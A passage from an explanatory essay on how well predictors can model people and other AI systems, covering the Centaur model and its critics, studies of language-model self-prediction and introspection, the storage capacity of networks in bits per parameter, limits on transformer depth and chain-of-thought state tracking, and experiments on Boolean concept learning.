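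Centaur is Llama 3.1 70B, a general language model from Meta, with a small number of added parameters, equal to 0.15 per cent of the original number. The researchers trained only the added parameters and left Llama's own unchanged. In training, they counted errors in predicting people's choices but not errors in predicting the instructions.

They trained it on 90 per cent of the participants and tested it on the rest. The table gives the average losses, where lower is better. The losses are calculated as for Solomonoff induction but with natural logarithms, so a coin toss between two options has a loss of 0.69 instead of one bit. Psychologists had built the specialised models for particular kinds of experiment. One example is prospect theory, which describes how people choose between gambles.

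| Test | Centaur | Llama without the training | Specialised models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task, new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Three options instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

Centaur's loss of 0.44 is equivalent to giving every actual choice a probability of 64 per cent. The specialised models' loss is equivalent to 57 per cent. Centaur beat them in all but one of the experiments they covered. The comparison somewhat favours Centaur, because each specialised model used one set of parameters for everybody, while Centaur's input includes a person's earlier choices, so it can adjust to individual habits.

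The other three rows come from experiments that were not in the training data. In the first, people had to learn which choices led to rewards. Centaur was trained on a version of this task with spaceships travelling to planets, and the new version had magic carpets instead. The second added a third option to a task in which people repeatedly choose between two sources of reward. The specialised model kept its parameters from the two-option version and did little better than random guessing, which has a loss of 1.10 with three options. Part of Centaur's lead therefore comes from how badly the specialised model transferred.

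Logical reasoning was the test furthest from the training data, since the researchers had kept all such studies out of Psych-101. The training helped here too. The questions came from an American law school admission test, which normally offers five answers, and a uniform guess among five has a loss of 1.61. If all the responses were choices among five answers, Centaur still did no better than guessing.

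Binz and colleagues gave an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama the same training. This smaller model predicted people's choices well in experiments close to its training data but was less reliable in unfamiliar ones.

All these figures measure how well a model predicts a person's next choice from their real history up to that point. To test imitation, the researchers had Centaur play whole sessions, with its own earlier choices as the history. In a two-option task, it earned 54.1 points on average and people earned 52.8. In the spaceship task, some people repeat whichever choice was last rewarded, and others work out where each choice usually leads. Centaur's simulated players included both types and mixtures of them, so it didn't just reproduce an average person.

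### What Centaur uses to make its predictions

We can't tell from a low loss what information a predictor used. Suppose someone in the garden experiment presses I 80 per cent of the time, whatever the tree looks like. A predictor that uses only this frequency, and no information about the trees, has a loss of 0.50, which is lower than the specialised models' average.

In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu argue that much of Centaur's advantage comes from patterns of this kind in people's successive choices. They found that Centaur still beat specialised models when they removed the task, and that in other tasks it did worse than those models when they removed the history of choices.

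Liu and Ding (2026), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, ran further tests on the four tasks on which Centaur had done best. In one condition, they deleted the instructions but kept the trials. In another, they deleted everything except the choices, leaving a string of letters. In a third, they replaced the instructions with an order to output J whenever a choice was due.

Centaur beat the specialised models on all four tasks, both without the instructions and with the false ones. It still beat them on two tasks when given only the letters. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on superficial statistical cues and doesn't truly understand the instructions.

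The three conditions differ in how much they support this. A reader could work out much of the garden task without the instructions, because the trials report what each choice earned and what the other would have earned. The false order tests obedience more than prediction. Centaur is trained to predict what people did, and once the record shows that a person chose I, a good predictor should conclude that this person isn't following the order.

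The bare letters are the strongest evidence, because no one could tell from them that the task was about trees. But people do tend to repeat or alternate their choices, and a predictor is right to use that. The result mainly weakens the argument that Centaur's lead over the specialised models shows it represents how people think about the task. Centaur also did significantly better with the original text than in any of the three conditions, so it uses at least some of what Liu and Ding removed.

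In Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, Ding compares Centaur to a student who has learned tricks for guessing exam answers. The comparison fits the familiar experiments better than the new ones, which Liu and Ding's study doesn't address. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, who wasn't involved in either study, told Live Science that four tasks can't refute the broader programme but do shift the burden of proof.

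### Predicting people without human limits

Other critics asked Centaur to do things that people can't. The University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'* reports that Bowers and his colleagues found Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times very different from people's. According to Science (2025), critics pointed out that the model recalled too many digits and gave superhuman reaction times. *Centaur: A model without a theory* objects more generally that nothing in the model imposes the basic limits of human cognition, so simple changes to an experiment can produce wildly implausible behaviour.

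Binz and colleagues measured how uncertain Centaur was about each choice and found that people tended to respond more slowly where it was more uncertain. This uncertainty helped to predict reaction times better than the uncertainty of Llama or the specialised models did. They never had Centaur produce a reaction time itself, which is a different task, and success at one doesn't imply success at the other.

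*Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls Centaur a path towards a model of behaviour without cognition, and argues that the same method would fit any data with enough statistical regularity, including data that don't come from people. Binz and colleagues had tested Centaur on a task from an earlier study, where people tried to predict the moves of other people and of an artificial agent in economic games. Those people found the agent harder to predict, and Centaur was right 64 per cent of the time about people and 35 per cent about the agent. This result doesn't settle the paper's argument, because a model trained to imitate participants should reproduce their difficulty with the agent, and the test doesn't show what would happen if someone trained the same network on the agent's moves.

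Binz and colleagues found that Centaur's internal numbers predicted brain scans of people doing the spaceship type of task better than Llama's did. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) disputes that such results show human-like mechanisms. According to *Minimal Cognitive Grid*, a post about that work, language-model agents that look up relevant documents predicted both choices and brain scans comparably well on the same task, without training on human data from it. If systems built so differently fit equally well, the fit can't show which of them works as people do.

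Binz and colleagues had not replied to Live Science's questions about Liu and Ding's study when the site published its article. Whalen reported in *Groundbreaking New AI Trained on Psychology Studies Can Predict Human Behavior* that Binz said at Centaur's launch that other researchers needed to validate the model. His team made it freely available for this purpose.

The original paper partly answers the complaint that prediction isn't explanation by using Centaur to improve a theory that people can read. The theory concerns an experiment in which participants chose between two products, each rated positively or negatively by four experts of differing reliability. Another language model, DeepSeek-R1, generated the hypothesis that people count the positive ratings and turn to the most reliable expert only to break a tie. This hypothesis fitted the data better than the three strategies in the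 original study, but not as well as Centaur.

The researchers then looked at the choices that Centaur predicted well and the new theory didn't. In all of them, people had picked the product with fewer positive ratings but the backing of a more reliable expert. So the researchers replaced the tie-break with a weighted average of the two rules. Suppose the best expert alone likes product A and the two least reliable experts like product B. Counting positive ratings gives A one point and B two. The rule that favours reliable experts weights the four ratings 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, so A still gets one point but B gets only 0.375. A person who puts 70 per cent of the weight on the second rule scores B at about 0.86 and chooses A, while a person who puts 30 per cent on it scores B at about 1.51 and chooses B. This simple formula fitted the data as well as Centaur did. The comparison with Centaur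 had shown the researchers that their theory was missing something predictable, though Centaur didn't explain what it was.

### Expecting people to be too rational

Language models without such training can make a more systematic mistake. In *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (2024), Ryan Liu and colleagues asked several models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, to predict people's choices between gambles. The predictions followed expected value, the average payoff of each gamble, more closely than people's choices do. Offered £45 for certain or a 50% chance of £100, many people take the £45, but a model with this bias would predict that they gamble, because the gamble's average payoff is £50.

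People make a similar assumption when they interpret what others do. Liu and colleagues found that when models inferred what a person wanted from that person's choices, their inferences closely matched people's. A model can therefore interpret people's choices much as other people do and still predict those choices badly.

Newer models still misjudge people, but it is less clear whether they consistently overestimate human rationality. *Take caution in using LLMs as human surrogates* (2025) found that nearly all advanced approaches failed to reproduce people's choices in a game that measures depth of reasoning, but it tested imitation rather than prediction. The persona prompts in the previous section produced far too many correct answers from simulated Norwegian readers and far too few from simulated Chinese mathematics pupils. Centaur's training greatly improved Llama's predictions, so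 Llama had misjudged people, but an average loss doesn't show whether it had overestimated their rationality.

### One model predicts another

When the target is another language model, researchers can collect as many of its answers as they like and can also change the model. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) used this to test whether a model knows anything about its own behaviour that an outsider couldn't learn from a record of that behaviour.

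A typical prompt asked for the next country after France, Japan and Portugal. The researchers recorded the model's answer. In a separate conversation, they described the prompt and asked the model for the second letter of the answer it would give. Other questions asked whether a number would be odd or even, or whether the model would choose the option that favoured short-term gain. The model had to reply without writing out any reasoning.

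Before training, models did about as well as always guessing the most common reply to that type of question. Binder and colleagues then trained each model on about 30,000 such questions about itself. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6 to 49.4 per cent on kinds of prompt it had not been trained on.

For the main comparison, they trained a second model on the same record of the first model's answers. If the record were the only source of information, a capable second model should have done as well as the first. The paper gives the following accuracies in figures.

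| Target | Predicting itself | Other predictor | Accuracy of other predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | GPT-4o | 31.8% |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | Llama 3.1 70B | 36.6% |
| GPT-4 | 49.6% | GPT-4o | 36.2% |

GPT-4o was the more capable model in the first pairing, but it trailed Llama by nearly 17 percentage points. More data didn't close the gap: in a separate test with different amounts of training, GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama levelled off at 35.2 per cent after about 10,000 examples. GPT-3.5, the weakest model, had an advantage of only 0.8 points in predicting itself.

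Binder and colleagues inferred that the other three models have privileged access to their own tendencies. One of their two further reasons was that the trained models matched the probabilities of their alternative answers fairly well, even though the training data included only each model's most likely answer. For example, if a model asked for an animal says "cat" 60 per cent of the time, "bear" 30 per cent and "bat" 10 per cent, it should predict "a" as the second letter of its answer 70 per cent of the time. On one such task, Llama's average error fell from 23.0 points to 8.7 after it was trained on its own answers, whereas the outsider's error was 21.3.

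The other reason came from changing the model's behaviour. The researchers took GPT-4o, which they had already trained to predict itself, and trained it further on 1,000 answers by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which also changed how it answered other prompts. This further training included no questions about itself. Its predictions then matched its new behaviour 35.4 per cent of the time and its old behaviour 21.7 per cent, so it wasn't just repeating memorized facts about itself.

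They suggest that a model does this by simulating itself. Given a sentence that begins "Near the summits of Mount", the early layers might arrive at "Fuji" and later layers pick out the "u". This would explain why the models failed at questions about longer answers, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write. A network can't compose a whole story internally before producing the first token of its reply.

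### Similarity as an alternative explanation

Self-simulation would also help a model predict any other model that tends to give the same answers. Suppose a model works out what it would say, reports the second letter, and gets this right half the time. If another model gives the same answer to 70 per cent of prompts, the same procedure is right about that model roughly 35 per cent of the time, ignoring lucky matches. These numbers are invented, but they produce a gap like the one in the table without any knowledge that is specifically about the self, because no other predictor is as similar to a model as the model itself.

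Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested this explanation with 21 open models. They asked each model about grammar and likely next words, then compared its replies with the probabilities it gave to the sentences and words. A model's replies predicted the probabilities of similar models better than those of less similar ones, but they predicted its own probabilities no better than those of a nearly identical model.

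Although this weakens the case for privileged access, it doesn't directly refute *Looking Inward*, because Song and colleagues didn't train their models to predict themselves, and Binder and colleagues also found little self-knowledge before training. But Binder and colleagues deliberately chose models that behaved differently from one another, so their experiment can't show whether a model predicts itself better because it is the target or only because it resembles the target. Even the experiment with Claude's answers fits both accounts, because if a model predicts by using its own inclinations, its predictions will change when those inclinations do. A better test would train a near-copy of the target on the target's answers and see whether it predicted them as well as the target did.

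Lindsey (2026) avoided the problem in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. He recorded the internal activity that a concept, such as text in capital letters, produces in a model, and added this pattern to the model's activity during an unrelated conversation. He then asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. A twin that read the same conversation could not know about the injection, because the pattern appears nowhere in the text.

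Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time with the best settings, and some other models did so less often. Lindsey calls the ability highly unreliable. The experiment tested models' reports of their present state, so it is evidence that they have some access to their own states, but it doesn't show that this access helps them predict their own future answers.

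### Stronger and weaker predictors

The table also shows that Llama, the weaker model, was right about GPT-4o 36.6 per cent of the time, while GPT-4o was right about Llama only 31.8 per cent of the time, although the two models predicted themselves about equally well. Llama's advantage may have nothing to do with the models' relative strength. The researchers trained them through different companies' systems, and one model's answers may have been easier for an outsider to guess.

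Predicting the second letter of a stronger model's answer is also much easier than matching its abilities. Two models can both continue a list of countries, for example, without either being advanced. Vinge's principle applies when making the prediction would give the weaker party the stronger one's skill, which isn't the case for these questions.

GPT-3.5 correctly predicted its own answers only 37.5 per cent of the time on the kinds of task used in training, and more capable models could predict its answers better than it could. This is evidence that greater capability can outweigh the advantage a model has in predicting itself. Binder and colleagues point to GPT-3.5's trouble with questions such as what the second letter of its answer would be. It can draw on its own tendencies to answer one way or another, but it can't reliably take the extra step of identifying a letter in the answer.

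GPT-4o, a stronger model, also did well at predicting whether Llama would change its answer after a user asked "Are you sure?" GPT-4o was right 76.5 per cent of the time and Llama 74.5 per cent, against 50 per cent for always giving the most common response. To predict this, Llama has to foresee its reaction to a challenge to an answer it hasn't yet given, which may be too much to simulate in one pass. If so, it can only rely on patterns in its recorded behaviour, which another model can learn just as well.

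None of these comparisons varies capability while holding similarity constant, so they don't show whether a stronger predictor does better on a weaker target than a weaker predictor does when both are equally similar to it. The two versions of Centaur come closest, because they had the same training data and differed mainly in size, and the larger one predicted people's choices in new experiments better. But the researchers didn't match the two for how closely they resembled people before training. One could separate the two factors by choosing a small and a large model that agree with a target on the same share of prompts, say 60 per cent, and training both on the same record of its answers.

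## How much a neural network can store, and how many steps it can compute

The larger version of Centaur has about nine times as many parameters as the smaller one, and 80 layers instead of 32. The number of parameters limits how much a network can store, while the number of layers limits how many steps it can compute in sequence before producing an answer. So a network can have plenty of room for facts but too few layers for a calculation.

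### Bits per parameter

To measure how much a network can store, researchers train it on random data they generate. They know exactly how many bits the data contain, and the network can't predict any part of the data from the rest. They add more data until the amount the network stores stops growing.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented up to 20 million people, each with a randomly chosen birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer. Specifying one of 67,200 possible dates takes about 16 bits, and one of 200 cities about 8. Everything about a person except the name comes to roughly 48 bits. The researchers turned these facts into English sentences, trained networks on them from scratch, and calculated the fewest bits a network must have stored to recall the facts as well as it did. This minimum was about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared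 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. At 2 bits per parameter, storing the details of a million such people would take 24 million parameters.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, used random strings instead. Each string had 64 tokens drawn from a list of 2,048, so each token carried 11 bits and each string 704. They calculated how many bits it would take to encode the strings using the trained network's probabilities, and counted the reduction as the amount the network had stored. For instance, a network that gives every correct token a probability of one half needs 64 bits to encode a string, so it has stored the other 640. In small GPT-style networks, the amount stored levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A network with 6.9 million parameters stored about 25 million bits, equivalent to about 36,000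 strings.

If each parameter can store 3.6 bits of memorized data, a billion parameters can store 3.6 billion bits, or 450 megabytes. At 2 bits each, they can store 250 megabytes. The parameters themselves take up 2,000 megabytes if each is 16 bits long, so most of that space doesn't hold memorized data. Making the parameters more precise adds little capacity. When Morris and colleagues doubled their length to 32 bits, average capacity rose only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

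The two studies differ in several ways that could explain the gap between 2 and 3.6 bits per parameter. The networks trained on random strings only had to reproduce what they had seen, while the others also had to learn English sentences that expressed the same fact in dozens of ways. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied the method of Morris and colleagues to examples with random labels and got 0.78 bits per parameter, so the 3.6 figure is specific to one kind of data and training. All these figures are lower bounds on what the parameters could hold, because training may not find the best way to use them.

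A newer study at first seems to contradict the earlier ones. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) trained one-layer networks on random facts of the form "Paris, capital of, France" and looked for the narrowest network that recalled every fact. A network's width is how many numbers it uses to represent each token. The required width grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts, so each extra unit of width let a network recall about 1.4 times as many facts. A width of 19 was enough for 49,920 facts, with only 4,617 parameters outside the table that lists the numbers for each token.

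But that table has 16,643 rows of 19 numbers, or about 316,000 more parameters, which is 99 per cent of the total. The facts contain about 700,000 bits, so the whole network stores about 2.2 bits per parameter. Basareh and colleagues suggest that language models may hold substantially more knowledge than earlier estimates indicate, but when they count every parameter, their own result for the six largest datasets is 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter, close to Allen-Zhu and Li's figure. Training the table also reduces the width a network needs. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026), networks needed a width of at least 512 to recall 16 relations, instead of 128, when the researchers fixed the table's numbers at random values and trained only the rest.

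### When the data exceed the capacity

The network with room for 36,000 random strings still stores about 25 million bits when it trains on 72,000, or half of each string on average. Passages of real text, unlike random strings, have things in common. Morris and colleagues found that predictions of new text got worse as the training data approached the network's capacity, and improved once the data exceeded it. One theory is that a network that can no longer memorize each passage has to save space by storing what the passages share.

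*The Cost of Compression* (2026) models the saving in storage with facts that determine other facts. The network has to store only the first set and can derive the rest, though its capacity doesn't increase. Basareh and colleagues tested this with two random relations and a third that combined them, as "mother" and "parent" combine into "grandmother". With at least 360 facts, the networks needed less width than they did for the same number of unrelated facts.

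Useless data also takes up space. When Allen-Zhu and Li made seven-eighths of the training text junk, networks that saw each useful fact 100 times stored one-twentieth as much useful knowledge. Marking the useful text with a special token reduced the loss to a factor of two. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) argues that in real language models, the space left for random facts is orders of magnitude smaller than the number of parameters, partly because structured knowledge takes up space. This claim has been argued rather than measured, but it is a good reason to treat 450 megabytes per billion parameters as an optimistic estimate of what an ordinary language model remembers.

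### Storage is not skill

A table of the products of all pairs of three-digit numbers has 810,000 entries, but a short multiplication procedure can replace it. A network that stores the procedure instead of the table needs far fewer bits and can also multiply longer numbers. The number of bits a network has stored is therefore a poor measure of how complex its behaviour can be.

Real language models show a similar difference between facts and skills. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) compiled 1,400 factual questions, from well known to very obscure, such as the year a minor museum opened. Across 93 open models, accuracy rose with the logarithm of the number of parameters. Newer models recalled no more than older ones of the same size, although earlier research had found that small models' general abilities were improving quickly. The test's design accounts for part of the link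 with size, because Li dropped questions that a weaker reference model got right and a stronger one got wrong.

A predictor needs storage when its target's behaviour is arbitrary. The earlier table of 1,024 random ten-bit replies, for instance, would fill about 5,100 parameters at 2 bits per parameter. If the target calculates its replies, the predictor needs less storage but must have enough steps to do the calculation.

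### Tracking five people through a list of swaps

Five people each have a room, and a list records who swapped rooms with whom. Ann, Ben and Cal start in rooms 1, 2 and 3. If Ann and Ben swap and then Ben and Cal swap, Ann ends up in room 2. If the same two swaps happen in the opposite order, she ends up in room 3, so counting the swaps isn't enough. Someone with a pencil would update the rooms after every swap, so 1,000 swaps would take 1,000 serial steps, because each step starts from the result of the last.

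A transformer processes all the lines of a list at once, and each layer passes its results to the next. With 32 layers, it does 32 rounds of calculation whether the list has ten lines or a thousand. A longer list only adds parallel work to each round.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that a circuit with a fixed number of layers can reproduce anything computed by a transformer whose numbers have limited precision, even if each component of the circuit only checks whether enough of its inputs are on. The problems that such circuits can solve at a reasonable size form a class called TC⁰. Tracking five objects is among the hardest problems in another class, NC¹, which most researchers believe, without proof, is larger than TC⁰. If they are right, no limited-precision transformer with a fixed number of layers can track five objects through lists of every length.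 For four objects or fewer, there are shortcuts that need only a fixed number of layers.

Under similar conjectures, these transformers also can't solve every system of linear equations or every planning problem exactly. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that such results apply only to sufficiently long inputs, so transformers may still succeed on short ones. They also suspect that any network design as easy to run in parallel as the transformer will have similar limits, and call this the parallelism tradeoff.

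A network can work out the result of 1,000 swaps in ten rounds instead of 1,000, though. In the first round, it combines lines 1 and 2 into a single rearrangement of the five rooms, lines 3 and 4 into another, and so on, all at the same time. That leaves 500 rearrangements, which it combines in pairs in the next round. After the tenth round only one is left, and it gives everyone's final room. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, proved that transformers can use this kind of method, so the number of layers has to grow only with the logarithm of the list's length. By their calculation, 32 layers are enough for sequences of up to 107 symbols and 80 layers for 440,000, so every four extra layers double the length. Making the network wider instead is impractical, because under the usual conjectures the width would have to grow faster than any power of the length.

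These proofs show that suitable parameters exist, but training might not find them. In the same paper's experiments, the number of layers that networks needed to learn such tasks did grow roughly as the theory predicts. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) examined what trained models do with lists of rearrangements. Some first compute whether the total number of swaps is odd or even, which rules out half of the possible orders (60 of 120 for five objects). They then combine the rearrangements in much the way described above.

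### Writing out the steps

The limit on rounds applies to a network that has to answer immediately. If the network can write down everyone's room after each swap, its notes become part of its input, and each token it writes gives it another pass through all its layers. A 32-layer network that writes 1,000 tokens has up to 32,000 rounds.

How much this helps depends on how many steps the network can write. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, proved that written steps add little if their number grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. If the number grows in proportion to the length, a transformer can track any system with a fixed set of states, including the five rooms. If it can grow as any fixed power of the length, transformers can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. *Chain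 of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) similarly shows that T written steps are enough to compute whatever a circuit with T components can compute.

Lee (2026), in *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models*, tested recent models on tracking the order of five objects. Without written reasoning, a 27-billion-parameter model gave the right order after two rearrangements in 3 of 100 trials. With written reasoning, it did so in 96 of 100, and it made no errors in the trials with 8, 16 and 32 rearrangements. It wrote about 230 to 250 tokens per rearrangement. Its written reasoning was entirely correct in 6 of 8 trials with 128 rearrangements, but in only 1 of 4 with 256.

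The limit on depth can't explain the failures at two rearrangements, because a few layers are enough to combine two. The model usually copied the last rearrangement as its answer, so it apparently hadn't learned to combine them in a single pass. *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2025) likewise found that small and older models did much worse once a problem involved two updates, while larger and newer ones declined less, particularly when they wrote out their reasoning. Some of the benefit of written steps may therefore come from replacing an unfamiliar calculation with many familiar ones.

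In a second test, Lee gave ten models lists of 1,000 room swaps. Three of them, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, got all five lists right by reasoning alone, while four got none right. Sonnet wrote about 3,100 reasoning tokens for 100 swaps, 9,000 for 300 and 27,700 for 1,000, so its reasoning grew nearly in proportion to the number of swaps, as expected from the theory.

Lee then had the models only read the list, in blocks of 50 lines, and report who swapped with whom, while a small program applied the swaps in order. All seven models that Lee tested both ways now got all five lists right. Sonnet's median time fell from 136 seconds to 10. Reading the blocks one after another would have taken about 83 seconds, so most of the saving came from reading them in parallel. With only five lists of each length, the test can't rank the models precisely. The lists were also so regularly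 formatted that a simple text-matching program could read them without a language model.

### Repeating layers and adding dots

A network can also compute more serial steps without writing anything, by sending its results through the same layers several times. This adds no parameters. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) measured storage in networks with 1 million to 40 million parameters and found about 2 bits per parameter, whether the data went through the layers once or four times. In *CHASE* (2026), a network that used four layers six times did better at modular arithmetic than one with 24 separate layers.

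*Closing the Loop* (2026) compared a looped language model with an ordinary one that had 2.7 times as many parameters and used the same amount of computing per answer. The looped model came within about a point of the larger one on mathematics and reading comprehension, but was further behind on knowledge and common sense. We would expect this if loops replace layers but not storage. The larger model also took less computing to train. According to *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026), Kohli and colleagues found that the number of loops needed for a correct answer rises in steps with the number of facts in a chain.

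Each loop updates every position in the text at once, whereas a written step adds one token. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) cites proofs that a looped transformer can do any deterministic calculation that written steps can in the same number of repetitions, and strictly more when that number is logarithmic. The five rooms example shows why, since 1,000 swaps can be combined in ten rounds if each round combines all the pairs at once.

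Meaningless extra tokens, such as a row of dots, give the network more places to work in parallel, but they add no rounds because the dots don't depend on earlier results. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) proves that with enough such padding, a transformer of fixed depth can solve every problem in TC⁰ and nothing beyond it, and that adding loops extends what it can solve. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024), padding improved performance on problems that split into independent parts.

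Filler tokens also help some large language models a little. In *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), 100 to 500 filler tokens raised a DeepSeek model's accuracy from 54 to about 72 per cent on additions that required recalling one fact. On additions that required two facts, 50 dots raised it only from 21.1 to 24.1 per cent. The filler had to come after the question because these models process each token using only what comes before it, so earlier dots can't help with the calculation.

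### Trading storage, steps and parallel work

Parameters, serial steps and parallel work can partly replace one another. The table gives four ways to work out who is in which room after 1,000 swaps, using stored tables. There are ten possible swaps of two people, so there are 10⁶ possible blocks of six swaps and 10¹² blocks of twelve.

| Method | Serial steps | Parallel workers | Entries in the largest table |
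|---|---|---|---|
| One swap at a time | 1,000 | 1 | 1,200 |
| Six swaps at a time | 167 | 1 | 1 million |
| Twelve swaps at a time | 84 | 1 | 1 trillion |
| Combining pairs | 10 | 500 | 14,400 |

Handling twelve swaps at a time instead of six halves the number of steps but makes the largest table a million times larger. Each entry takes about 7 bits, so at 2 bits per parameter the larger table would need 3.5 trillion parameters. Parallel work is a much better substitute for sequential steps here, because two rearrangements of five rooms always combine into one that is no more complicated than either.

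Many calculations don't have this property. In Rule 110, the cellular automaton from the section on simulation, a cell's next state depends on three cells, but its state ten steps later depends on 21. A table that covers ten steps at once therefore has 2²¹, or about two million, entries instead of eight, and each additional step multiplies its size by four. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) calls a problem inherently serial if even a very large number of parallel processors can't solve it in a few rounds. It conjectures that predicting colliding bodies, planning and answering mathematical questions are inherently serial, along with Rule 110. The room swaps aren't inherently serial, although a network that answers in one pass can fail at them.

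Liu and colleagues acknowledge two limits to their claim. A problem can be inherently serial in general even though most cases in practice can be solved in parallel, and an approximate answer may need far fewer steps than an exact one.

A deadline affects the three resources differently. Training sets the parameters in advance, so a large network can use the results of computation done before the task began. Parallel work has to happen before the deadline, but adding processors lets more of it happen at once. Serial steps take time however many processors there are. Williams's method of saving memory doesn't help meet a deadline either, because it takes far longer than the original calculation.

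A target that makes each decision in 1,000 serial steps of ten milliseconds takes ten seconds to decide. A predictor that knows the target's program and takes one millisecond per step can simulate the decision exactly in one second. If it is unsure what the target knows, it has time to try nine other possibilities before the target decides. But the extra speed is useful only if the predictor spends it on the right calculation. The original Maia, for example, predicted human chess moves less accurately when researchers added a search for good moves.

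Now suppose that the target's 1,000 steps take one millisecond each and the predictor's take 50. The predictor has time for only 20 steps before the target moves. If the target is working out room swaps, ten rounds of combining pairs are enough, provided the predictor has 500 parallel workers. If the target is running Rule 110, each of the predictor's steps would have to cover 50 of the target's, which requires a table with about 2.5 × 10³⁰ entries. If the predictor were only five times slower, it could use the table that covers ten steps and finish in half a second. A predictor can therefore use storage to make up for being moderately slower than its target, but if it is much slower, it can usually make only approximate or statistical predictions, unless the target's calculation has a shortcut.

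In Lee's test, a shortcut predicts one model's answers but not another's. GPT-6.1 Sol took a median of 314 seconds to reason through 1,000 swaps, but 28 seconds when it only read the list and a program applied the swaps. Sol's reasoning led to the right rooms on all five lists, so someone using the faster method would have known its answers nearly five minutes early, without simulating its reasoning. GPT-6.1 Terra got all five lists wrong when it reasoned alone, so the faster method, which gives the right rooms, doesn't predict which wrong rooms Terra will name.

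## Experiments on the patterns people can learn

Researchers can count a network's parameters and layers, but they have to infer a person's limits from behaviour. One way is to give people patterns of increasing complexity and see which ones they fail to learn or remember. If people store patterns in compressed form, a pattern should be harder to learn the longer its shortest description is. Measuring that length requires a description language, and experiments have assumed different ones.

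### Categories and the length of a rule

In 1961 Roger Shepard, Carl Hovland and Herbert Jenkins studied how people learn categories of objects that have three features with two values each. For example, an amoeba's nucleus might be large or small, round or angular, and dark or pale. This gives eight kinds of amoeba, and each category contains four of them. There are only six types of category if those that differ only by swapping features or values count as the same type. People found type I easiest to learn, followed by type II, then types III, IV and V, which were about equally hard, and finally type VI.

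Feldman (2000), in *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning*, proposed that this order follows the length of the shortest logical formula for each category. Let a stand for "large", b for "round" and c for "dark". A prime means "not", letters side by side mean "and", and a plus sign means "or". The type I category of small nuclei is simply a′, which has one letter. A type VI category contains the amoebas with either none or exactly two of the three properties, and its formula has ten letters:

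a(b′c + bc′) + a′(b′c′ + bc)

This formula is long because no single feature helps to identify members. Half of the large amoebas and half of the small ones belong to the category, and the same is true of the other two features. Even two features together don't help, so a learner has to check all three every time. Listing the four members would take 12 letters, so the type VI rule saves only two, while the type I rule saves 11.

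Feldman tested 41 types of category, with three or four features and two to four objects in the smaller group. For categories like those above, people studied all eight amoebas for 20 seconds and then sorted them one at a time. Accuracy fell as the formulas became longer. People also did better when the smaller group was labelled "examples" and the larger one "not examples". Formula length and labelling together explained about half of the variation in accuracy.

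The labelling effect helps explain the older finding that people learn "large and round" more easily than "large or round", although both rules use two features. Of the four combinations of size and shape, one is an example of the first rule and three are examples of the second.

Finding the shortest formula is computationally intractable in general, so Feldman used approximate methods. Vigo (2006) showed in *A Note on the Complexity of Boolean Concepts* that some of the six types have shorter formulas than Feldman's. For example, Feldman's formula for type III was a′(bc)′ + ab′c, which has six letters, but a′c′ + b′c describes the same four amoebas with four.

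| Type | Rule | Feldman's length | Shortest length |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | small | 1 | 1 |
| II | large and round, or small and angular | 4 | 4 |
| III | pale and small, or dark and angular | 6 | 4 |
| IV | at most one of large, round and dark | 6 | 5 |
| V | small but not both round and dark, or large, round and dark | 6 | 6 |
| VI | none or exactly two of large, round and dark | 10 | 10 |

With the shorter formulas, type III should be as easy as type II and easier than type V, but people don't find it so. The exact match with the six types therefore depended on formulas that Feldman hadn't fully shortened. But the easiest type still has the shortest formula and the hardest type the longest.

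The lengths also depend on which operations the language contains. If it had a symbol for "an even number of", the type VI rule would need only three letters, the fewest possible for a rule that depends on all three features. The difficulty of type VI is therefore partly evidence about which operations come naturally to people.

Goodwin and Johnson-Laird review several rival explanations in *The acquisition of Boolean concepts*. Vigo (2009) developed one of them in *Categorical invariance and structural complexity in human concept learning*, based on whether objects stay in a category when a feature changes. A small amoeba in the type I category stays in it if its shape or shade changes, but changing any one feature of an amoeba in a type VI category removes it from the category. In *The logic of human learning*, Chater (2000) called Feldman's result important but asked how far it would extend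 beyond categories with logical rules.

### Compressing a sequence of tones

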